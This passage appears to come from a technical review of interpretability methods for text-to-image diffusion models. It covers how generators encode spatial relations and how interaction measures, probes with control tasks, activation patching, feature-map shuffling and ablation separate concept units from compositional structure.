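Wang, Fan and Pan changed the arrangement of objects in a picture by editing a word vector. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they took the vector for "square", subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours. The paper gives examples but no success rate. The examples are still direct evidence that the generator uses the part of the vector that encodes the relation, and that one vector can hold both an object and a relation, with the relation as a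 separate direction.

This way of storing the relation turned out to be fragile. All training prompts had the form "square is above circle", and adding "the" was enough to upset the model:

| Prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| square is above the circle | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| square above the circle | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| the square is above the circle | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

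In the T5 model, adding "the" improved the matching of colours to shapes from 0.82 to about 0.90, but it also put objects in the wrong places. With "the" before the second shape, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the test prompts asked for left and right equally often. Wang, Fan and Pan found that the extra "the" shifts the word vector for the second shape in a direction that overlaps with some of the relation vectors, so the generator moves the object as it would for a relation word.

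They attribute the fragility to reading the relation and the object from a single word. Results from the CLIP model cast doubt on this, because it also relies on one word for both, yet adding "the" did it no harm. In a smaller version of the CLIP model that they examined closely, hiding the relation word again made little difference, and the second shape word again mattered most. Two heads in the first layer turned the relation part of the second shape word's vector into gradients. Switching off both heads reduced relation accuracy almost to chance, with some damage to shapes and colours. The T5 model's fragility probably came from the particular way T5's vectors change with context, combined with training prompts that never contained "the". A large generator learns from far more varied captions and would probably learn to ignore this change.

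### What the circuits suggest about neurons

A concept-selective neuron for squares would have a late and limited role in these models. In the version with random vectors, the object head brings "square" to certain patches, and the neuron would presumably become active there. Its feature map would then show where the square is, but the relation head would already have chosen that location. This fits the first ablation, which disturbed the arrangement far more than the shapes. The square neurons were probably still active, but in the wrong patches.

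The tags are a better candidate for representing structure. A tag marks the place of the first object, whether that object is a square, a circle or a triangle, so the tag is the role and the shape is the filler. The prompts "square above circle" and "circle above square" should therefore produce the same tag at the top of the canvas, but the object head should bring a different shape there.

The tags should also differ between two prompts that ask for the same picture. "Square above circle" puts the tag for the first object at the top, and "circle below square" puts it at the bottom, although the square is on top in both pictures. If the tags do differ, they encode how the prompt describes the scene and can't be worked out from the finished layout.

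A tag is a pattern of values in the channels of a patch, so a single neuron might encode it. Network dissection would have trouble finding such a neuron, because its active region would match squares, circles and triangles equally badly. The tag could also be spread over many channels, and then no single neuron would stand out. Wang, Fan and Pan studied attention heads and word vectors, not individual neurons, so their results fit either possibility. With T5, researchers would also have to search the text encoder, where the relation is a direction across the 4,096 entries of a word's vector.

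### Neurons for relations in a language model

Neurons in language models can be selective for a relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 factual relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, in two sizes of Llama-2. They count both the hidden channels and the output channels of the MLP layers as neurons, which is a slightly broader definition than the one used so far. By this definition, the smaller model has about 836,000 neurons.

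For each relation, the researchers gave the model prompts about it, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", and four times as many prompts about other relations. They ranked the neurons by how well their activity separated the two groups and kept the top 3,000, most of which were in the middle layers. They then set these 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model about 50 new facts whose subjects had not appeared in the earlier prompts.

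Switching off the neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The companies and people in the test were new, so the neurons must contribute something to the relation that doesn't depend on a particular subject. Switching them off usually lowered accuracy in five other languages too, so they aren't just sensitive to English phrases.

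The same neuron can serve more than one relation. The sets for "father" and "mother" share 2,053 neurons, partly because the two sets of facts have many subjects in common. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes harmed and sometimes improved performance on another that seemed only loosely related. Few relations depended on a handful of neurons. For facts about which constellation a star belongs to, however, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50%.

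Liu, Chen and colleagues also applied their method to concepts such as companies and landmarks. Some neurons were in the sets for both a relation and a concept linked to it, but most were in only one. A catalogue of concept neurons in this language model would therefore leave out most of the neurons selective for relations.

This makes it plausible that an image generator could have neurons for "above" or "left of", but the model would also have to keep track of which object is where. A neuron that was active for every prompt with "left of" couldn't do this. The problem hardly arises with a question about a company's chief executive, which names the company and asks for the person, leaving little doubt about their roles.

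### How far the small circuits extend

Wang, Fan and Pan tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a diffusion transformer trained on ordinary pictures that also reads prompts through T5. The model was poor at the task, and only eight of 30 pairs of objects gave results worth analysing, partly because it tended to put certain objects on one side regardless of the prompt.

Wang, Fan and Pan again hid one word at a time in PixArt-Sigma's best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human". Hiding the relation word had the largest effect, and the nouns also carried some information about position. The researchers consider this consistent with their small models, but it differs in an important way from the small T5 model, where hiding the relation word had little effect. PixArt-Sigma seems to use both the relation word and the nouns to place objects, at least for this one prompt.

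They also searched PixArt-Sigma's weights for heads that turn relation words into gradients, and found three good candidates. The search needs no images because it only compares each head's map of match scores with an ideal gradient. They note that only ablation can show whether heads found this way matter, and they don't report ablating these three.

*Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) includes an example in which the attention maps for "corgi" and "teapot" are diffuse and overlap at first. During denoising they separate, until the corgi's map is on the left and the teapot's on the right, as the prompt specifies. This resembles how heads in the small models gradually focus. But the maps would also separate if attention merely followed objects that something else had placed, so the example can't show what put the corgi on the left.

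Combinations left out of training would be a harder test of the small circuits. The relation head marks the same region for any shape, so a model with one ought to be able to place two shapes it has never seen together. Wang, Fan and Pan didn't test this. Jeong and colleagues held out pairings of colours with directions, and their models often failed. Those models may not have developed a separate relation head. Their task was also more exacting, since each direction covered only 18 degrees. A gradient over the whole canvas is too coarse for that, because the right place for the second sphere depends on exactly where the brown sphere is.

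The two studies also disagree about the likely cause of failures in large generators. Wang, Fan and Pan suspect the text encoder, because their image networks learned relations almost equally well from random vectors. Jeong and colleagues replaced the encoder in their models with one they had trained separately to keep the properties distinct. This helped a little in a U-Net and somewhat more in a diffusion transformer, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were left out. They conclude that the encoder can't be the only cause. The findings are compatible if a good encoder makes relations easier to learn but doesn't ensure that the generator can apply them to new combinations.

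Heads like those in the small models would also explain the mistake that Gu and colleagues observed. Such a head would treat "left" as the left of the canvas, whichever way the man is facing. To put a dog on the man's own left, the generator would have to combine the word with the direction he faces, and nothing in the small circuits does that. The mistake could also come from training captions. People may usually describe pictures from the viewer's side, in which case a generator with different circuits would learn to make the same mistake. The leading generators got this kind of prompt right more often than the weaker ones, but most of the leading ones are closed, so outside researchers can't check whether the improvement comes from the image network or from a language model that rewrites the prompt.

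## Tests that separate concepts from structure

Small transformers that draw two plain shapes are easy to analyze. In a larger generator, researchers more often start with a unit that already has a label, such as "square", and ask whether it encodes anything besides squares. To find out, they need a separating test, which gives different results for a unit that encodes only a concept and one that also encodes how concepts are composed.

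Take two invented units. The table gives each one's average activity when the picture shows a single object:

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Unit B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Unit A responds mainly to squares, with a slight preference for red. Unit B responds to red squares and to little else. A test that separates concepts from structure must give different results for A and B, and the difference must come from the pairing of colour with shape.

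### Why the usual tests fail

The quickest way to learn what a unit responds to is to look at the pictures that activate it most strongly. For both A and B, these are pictures of red squares. Someone who looked at the top twenty would give both units the same label, because the units differ in how they respond to blue squares.

Overlap scores can miss the difference for a similar reason. With the 1% threshold that Bau and colleagues used in 2020, both masks would contain only red squares if red squares filled at least 1% of the test pictures, and A and B would have nearly the same IoU for every concept. A threshold of 0.5 would distinguish them better, because A's mask would cover all squares and B's only the red ones. If red and blue squares covered equal areas, B's IoU for "square" would be 0.5. But a unit that responded to squares regardless of color and missed half of them at random would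 also score 0.5.

Ablating A or B and counting square pixels doesn't help either. If both units help draw what they respond to, and the test pictures include blue squares, ablating B would remove fewer squares than ablating A. But a small loss could also mean that B is one of many units that help draw squares. Counting correct relations instead of pixels has another problem, because removing a square also removes its relations to other objects. Ablating a unit that registers only squares would therefore lower the relation score too.

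### Measuring an interaction

The difference between A and B appears when all four responses enter one sum. Write $r$ for a unit's response to an object. The interaction is

$$I = r(\text{red square}) - r(\text{red circle}) - r(\text{blue square}) + r(\text{blue circle})$$

For unit A this is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.0 = 0, and for unit B it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The measure compares the effect of colour on a unit's response to squares with its effect on the response to circles. Changing blue to red raises A's response by 0.1 for either shape, but raises B's by 0.8 for a square and not at all for a circle.

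Suppose that a unit's responses add up when a picture contains two objects. The swapped pair then gives:

| | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 + 0.0 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 |

For any unit, the difference between its totals in the two pictures equals its interaction, because both come from the same four numbers with the same signs. A unit with no interaction therefore has the same total in both pictures, however strongly it responds to colours and shapes.

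This depends on the responses adding up. If a researcher records a unit's highest value instead of its total, unit A gives 0.9 for one picture and 0.8 for the other, so it seems to tell them apart. One object may also weaken or strengthen a unit's response to its neighbour, so it is safer to also record responses for the two-object pictures than to predict them from single objects. A generator's activations also vary with the starting noise, so each response should be an average over many pictures. Shuffling the picture labels and recomputing $I$ many times shows how large an interaction can arise by chance.

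An interaction can also come from a ceiling on a unit's activity. For example, a unit whose activity can't exceed 1 might respond with 0 to blue circles, 0.8 to red circles, 0.8 to blue squares and 1 to red squares. Its interaction is −0.6, and its total is 1.0 for a red square with a blue circle and 1.6 for a red circle with a blue square. The totals carry information about which colour belongs to which shape, even though the unit is effectively a "red or square" detector. Later layers may or may not use that information.

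### Combinations the generator has never seen

Unit B could be a feature for red squares, learned from many pictures of that common combination. An interaction on familiar objects is not enough to distinguish a memorised combination from a general way of joining colours to shapes.

Testing a generator on combinations held out of its training data can separate concepts from structure. For example, a researcher trains a generator on pictures that contain red things and squares but no red squares, then asks it for a red square. If the generator draws one correctly and some units show an interaction between "red" and "square", the network must have computed the pairing from its parts. If interactions appear only for combinations in the training data, the units are more likely to have memorised them.

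The training data should exclude all four objects in the swapped pair of pictures, but still show each colour with other shapes and each shape with other colours. Excluding only the red square would leave a familiar blue square and a familiar red circle in the other picture, and a unit could distinguish the pictures by responding to those. The test also needs an untrained copy of the network for comparison. Layers with random weights mix their inputs nonlinearly, so some of their units will show interactions for any combination, familiar or not.

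Researchers cannot withhold red squares from the training data of a large generator that is already trained. Searching the training captions for rare combinations helps only partly, because an image may show a combination that its caption omits. Researchers could instead teach the generator a new object from a few images that show it in one colour, then prompt for the object in another colour.

The new combination must also be absent from the generator's input. The method in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with one picture of an unseen combination, such as a digit in a new colour. It searches the diffusion model for familiar kinds of picture that resemble the picture and combines them into a new target for generation. This worked better than using the picture alone or the nearest trained class. But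 the first picture already shows which colour goes with which digit, so success doesn't show that the model could have paired them from a description.

### Probing swapped pairs

A probe extends the test from one unit to many. The researcher generates many swapped pairs, records a layer's activations for each picture, and trains a probe to tell which arrangement the finished picture has. Both pictures of a pair belong in the same set, either training or test. If they were split, a probe that had memorised the scene in training would give the test picture the same label as its partner, which is always wrong.

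The probe's input matters more than its overall score. Suppose that each concept unit responds to one concept and does so equally strongly everywhere in the picture. A probe on these units should then be able to read the following:

| Input and probe | Which concepts are present | Which colour belongs to which shape | Which object is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals over positions, any probe | Yes | No | No |
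| Full maps, linear probe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full maps, probe that can multiply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We would therefore expect success with full maps even if the units encode only their concepts. But success with totals would mean that the units also encode something else, which may be an interaction or a preference for certain places in the picture.

Averages taken over a whole image can still hold a lot of information about position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, pasted a small photograph into one cell of a black grid and trained a convolutional network to name the cell. The network averaged each feature map over all positions just before its output, yet it named the cell correctly every time, even with 49 cells. When the researchers trained a version that shuffled the order of the averaged channels, accuracy for 49 cells fell to about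 21%. The averages encoded position because different channels responded to different places. These networks were trained to locate the photograph, but Islam and colleagues report that networks trained for ordinary image recognition also keep some of this information.

The same comparison should include the unlabelled units. If the arrangement can be predicted from their totals but not from those of the concept units, then the labelled set is missing units that carry information about the arrangement. In a layer with 20 concept units and 492 others, the larger group has an unfair advantage, so the concept units should be compared with many random sets of 20 drawn from the others.

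### Control labels and untrained networks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorising a probe can do. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only word by word. The difference between its two scores is its selectivity:

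| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, width 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, width 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the wide one could memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word is present from the first layer, and a probe can exploit this. A probe on a layer with many concept units might similarly exploit how easy it is to tell which objects are present.

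Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Whole pictures raise the same difficulty. One possible design uses pictures of an animal and a vehicle, each labeled by whether the animal is on the left. For the control, the researcher tosses a coin for each combination, such as cat and bus, to decide whether to keep or reverse its labels. A probe can solve the control only by learning how the coin fell for each combination. If it does well on the real labels and badly on the control, it has probably found information about position that different animals and vehicles share.

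This design also addresses part of an objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. In the original control task, a word such as "love" always has the same tag, although in real sentences it may be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it unlike the real task. With the coin tosses, pictures of a cat and a bus can have either label, depending on the arrangement.

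Sources also disagree about what selectivity measures. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a network genuinely encodes the property. A result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this less certain. Probes were substantially less accurate on the control task when they read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Two layers may therefore differ in selectivity because one makes objects easier to memorise, even if both hold the same information about structure.

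An untrained network of the same design gives a second baseline, because random layers pass on much of their input. How much training seems to matter depends on the score. Uselis and colleagues tested their sums of object vectors for rendered scenes in two ways. A probe identified the objects from these sums with an accuracy of 0.98 for CLIP and 0.90 for an untrained image encoder, so training seems to add little by this score. The difference was larger in a search for the real scene whose vector was closest to each sum, which found the right scene with an accuracy of 0.93 for CLIP and 0.25 for the untrained encoder. Unlike a probe, this search can't learn to ignore irrelevant variation.

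Even a selective probe that beats both baselines shows only that the activations contain the information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained language models on data in which a property never varied, so learning it would not have helped the models. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

### Copying activations between two runs

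Ablation changes everything that a unit contributes. Copying values from another run changes only what differs between the two runs, and swapped pairs are well suited to this. For an image generator, the procedure would be:

1. Generate a picture for "a cat to the left of a dog" and save the values of the chosen units at every denoising step.
2. Start again from the same noise with the prompt "a dog to the left of a cat", and overwrite the same units with the saved values at each step.
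3. Record where the cat and the dog end up, and whether both are still recognisable.

The two prompts contain the same words in a different order, and both runs start from the same noise, so any difference between the saved values and the ones they replace must come from the word order. If replacing the values makes the animals change places, the chosen units are enough to carry the arrangement. Surkov and colleagues ran this type of experiment in SDXL Turbo, transferring features from one run to another, but none of their edits rearranged the objects.

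Researchers have used this method, activation patching, on language models for several years. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how the choice of prompts determines what an experiment can find. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", copying values from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the first prompt shows where it handles the language. For image generators, the pair "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat" would also be useful. Both prompts describe the same layout, so units whose values differ between them reflect the wording or the order in which the animals are named.

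The result also depends on the direction of copying. If a model needs both components A and B to produce a correct output, copying A's correct value into a failing run changes nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying A's wrong value into a successful run makes it fail. The results are reversed if either component is sufficient by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that copying from a successful run into a failing one tests whether activations are sufficient, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary.

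With a swapped pair, neither run is a failure, so one experiment can test both necessity and sufficiency if the researcher scores it in enough detail. For example, copying only the cat units might put the cat on the left while the dog stays there too. The old arrangement needed the cat units' old values, since it disappeared without them, but the new values aren't enough to produce the new arrangement. A score that recorded only whether the cat was left of the dog would not show that the old arrangement had gone.

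Copying can also show whether attention acts through concept units. A researcher copies an attention head's output from one run to the other while holding the cat and dog units at their original values. If copying the output alone makes the animals change places, but they stay put when the units are held fixed, the head affects the arrangement through those units. If they still change places, the head must also affect the arrangement by another route.

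Copying whole feature maps will probably move objects, as moving learned features did in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But this could work even if the cat units don't respond to the instruction "left of".

### Moving activity while keeping its total

A researcher can test whether later layers use the locations of a unit's activity by rearranging the values in its feature map. The total stays the same, so a later layer that used only the total would respond as before.

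In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers by shuffling the positions in each feature map separately, so that values from the same place no longer lined up. Shuffling in the last 30% of the layers reduced the accuracy of a trained network, VGG-16, from 74.10% to 23.49% on a task with 100 classes. But when they trained the same architecture with the shuffling in place from the start, it reached 74.07%. The first network had therefore come to rely on the arrangement of its feature maps, even though the task could be done without it. Similarly, if shuffling made a generator perform worse, that would show that this particular network relies on the arrangement, but not that every generator must.

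In a generator, the most informative comparison is between shuffling maps together and shuffling them separately. Take a grid with two positions, where the red and square units have the map (1,0) and the blue and circle units have (0,1). If all four maps trade their two positions, the red square and the blue circle change places and each keeps its colour. If only the two colour maps do so, red now coincides with the circle and blue with the square:

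| | Red | Blue | Square | Circle | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | Red square on the left, blue circle on the right |
| All maps exchanged | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | Blue circle on the left, red square on the right |
| Colour maps exchanged | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | Blue square on the left, red circle on the right |

Each unit's total activation stays the same throughout. If the generated images match the table, the generator binds colours to shapes by their shared position. If the square stays red after its colour maps have moved, some other signal must link the colour to the shape.

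Randomly shuffling a larger map scatters a compact object over the grid, which hardly ever happens in an ordinary picture. Shifting the whole map keeps its shape. Copying a map from another picture where the same object is elsewhere is even less disruptive, though the copied map's total may need a small adjustment.

### Harming one thing at a time

Double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries, requires two interventions. One harms object identity but not relations, so the generator draws the wrong objects in the right arrangement, and the other does the reverse. The closest example in an image generator is the relation head and the object head in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*.

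The test needs two interventions, one that harms only the relations between objects and one that harms only the objects' identities, because relations may be more fragile. If a generator has only just learned to place objects correctly, almost any damage could upset the arrangement before it affected the objects. An ablation that harms only relations would then be weak evidence of what the ablated units do. The intervention that harms only identity rules out this explanation, because it shows that damage doesn't always affect relations first.

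The scores for objects and for their arrangement have to be independent of each other. Suppose a model draws both objects correctly in 90% of pictures and arranges them correctly in 98% of those. If a relation counts as correct only when both objects are correct, its score is about 88%. An ablation that reduced the share of pictures with both objects correct to 60%, but had no effect on arrangement, would lower the relation score to about 59%. Scoring relations only in pictures with both objects avoids this, but when an ablation changes which objects appear, it isn't clear which pictures should count as correct. In that case, a researcher can check whether any two objects are in the positions described in the prompt.

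A double dissociation is good evidence that identity and relations depend on at least partly different units. The identity units may still carry information about relations that the generator also gets from elsewhere.

### Confounds and remedies

A generator may draw an apple in a basket because apples usually lie in baskets, regardless of the relation in the prompt. Its mistakes will also tend to show the common arrangement. Swapping the two objects in a prompt is therefore useful only when both versions are about equally familiar, as with a cat and a dog. An apple in a basket is a poor choice because a basket in an apple is so unusual. The researcher can check for a bias by leaving out the relation, generating many pictures for "a cat and a dog", and counting how often each animal is on the left. Combinations held out of the training data are a stronger test, since the data then can't favour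 the right answer.

An intervention may fail or succeed because it puts the network in a state that it never produces by itself and hasn't learned to handle. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) disturbed prompts either by replacing a key word with a similar one or by adding random noise to the word's vector. In a test of factual recall, adding noise made the effect of the most important layers look two to five times as large as replacing the word did. In another task, noise made an attention head seem harmful, although earlier research had found it helpful. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend replacing words.

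Swapped prompts follow this advice, but copying only some of the units can still create an unnatural mixture, as the door insertions in the sky probably did. Copying all the units at a position shows whether the mixture caused the result. Another check is to change the same number of random units by the same amount. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the right concepts' vectors from CLIP's picture vectors, a probe could barely identify the concepts, but its accuracy was still 0.99 when they subtracted the wrong concepts' vectors. The damage therefore depended on which vectors they subtracted and wasn't caused by subtraction itself.

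If two units carry the same information, ablating one may have no effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that erasing one copy can also make the network fail even though the information remains. Suppose a property $y$ occurs twice in the activations, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. The network fails at its task if later layers read only the first copy, but is unaffected if they read only the second.

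Both patterns occurred in small networks that tracked a running property of a string, such as how deeply its brackets were nested. Jiang removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the first one's accuracy in every case. Both scored 1.000 in one network, and in another the first scored 0.987 and the second 0.988. The remedy is to keep finding and removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and to compare the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained language models adapted to such tasks, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. A nonlinear probe might still find some of the information, so the method can't guarantee that all of it is gone.

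In all of Jiang's pretrained models, the layer where a property was easiest to read with a probe came several blocks after the layer where removing it did the most damage. A researcher who intervened only where the probe worked best could therefore underestimate how much a generator relies on that property.

Redundancy can also appear during the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which become more active when another head is switched off. In one study, these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A relation head in an image generator may therefore still be important even if switching it off has only a small effect.

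**Preferences for places.** Suppose a cat unit responds with 0.9 to a cat on the left and 0.6 to a cat on the right, and ignores dogs. Its total response differs between "cat left of dog" and "dog left of cat", and the interaction of animal with side is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = 0.3. The unit would respond the same way if the dog were missing, although these results can make it seem to encode a relation. Showing the cat alone on each side reveals the preference. Placing both animals in the left half of the picture and then both in the right half also helps, since a unit that encoded "left of" should keep responding to their order.

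A control task can measure how much of a probe's score comes from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for language models, where a probe might score well just by recognising a state's place in the sequence. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same place, so each place keeps its share of successes but the labels no longer match individual states. In pictures, a researcher would choose one object, such as the cat, and shuffle the labels "left of the dog" and "right of the dog" among pictures in which the cat stands in the same place. Both labels must occur at each place, or the shuffling would change nothing.

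**Mistakes by the segmenter.** A segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs may overlook a door in the sky because doors never appear there. The researcher would blame the generator for the segmenter's mistake. Plain shapes on a grey background largely avoid the problem, and *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* could score them with conventional image-processing software. For realistic pictures, the researcher can paste doors into walls and skies and see how many the segmenter finds. Suppose it finds 95% of those in walls and 40% of those in the sky, and the experiment counted new doors at 60% of wall positions and 2% of sky positions. Dividing by the detection rates gives about 63% and 5%, so the difference would remain. People who don't know which pictures come from an intervention should also check a random sample, because the segmenter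 may do worse on pictures that the intervention has damaged.

### From results to conclusions

No single test shows both what information the units carry and how the generator uses it. The table applies only if the researcher has dealt with the confounds.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The unit has no interaction, and its total is the same for both pictures of a swapped pair | The total registers concepts only; the full map may still carry layout |
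| Moving the unit's activity moves the object, but its total stays the same across the swapped pair | The generator uses the unit's map for layout; the unit need not register the instruction |
| The unit has an interaction for familiar combinations but none for held-out ones | It has probably memorised particular combinations |
| Interactions also appear for held-out combinations, beyond those of an untrained network | The network computes the pairing from its parts |
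| A probe does equally well on an untrained network or on control labels | The probe result is no evidence that the network has learned structure |
| A selective probe succeeds, but copying the same units between runs changes nothing | The information is readable there, but the generator doesn't use it or has another copy |
| Concept units fail the probe and copying tests, while other units pass both | Structure depends on units outside the catalogue of concepts |
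| Exchanging colour maps, with all totals kept, exchanges the objects' colours | The generator binds colour to shape by shared position |
| One intervention harms only identity and another harms only relations | Identity and relations depend on at least partly different units |
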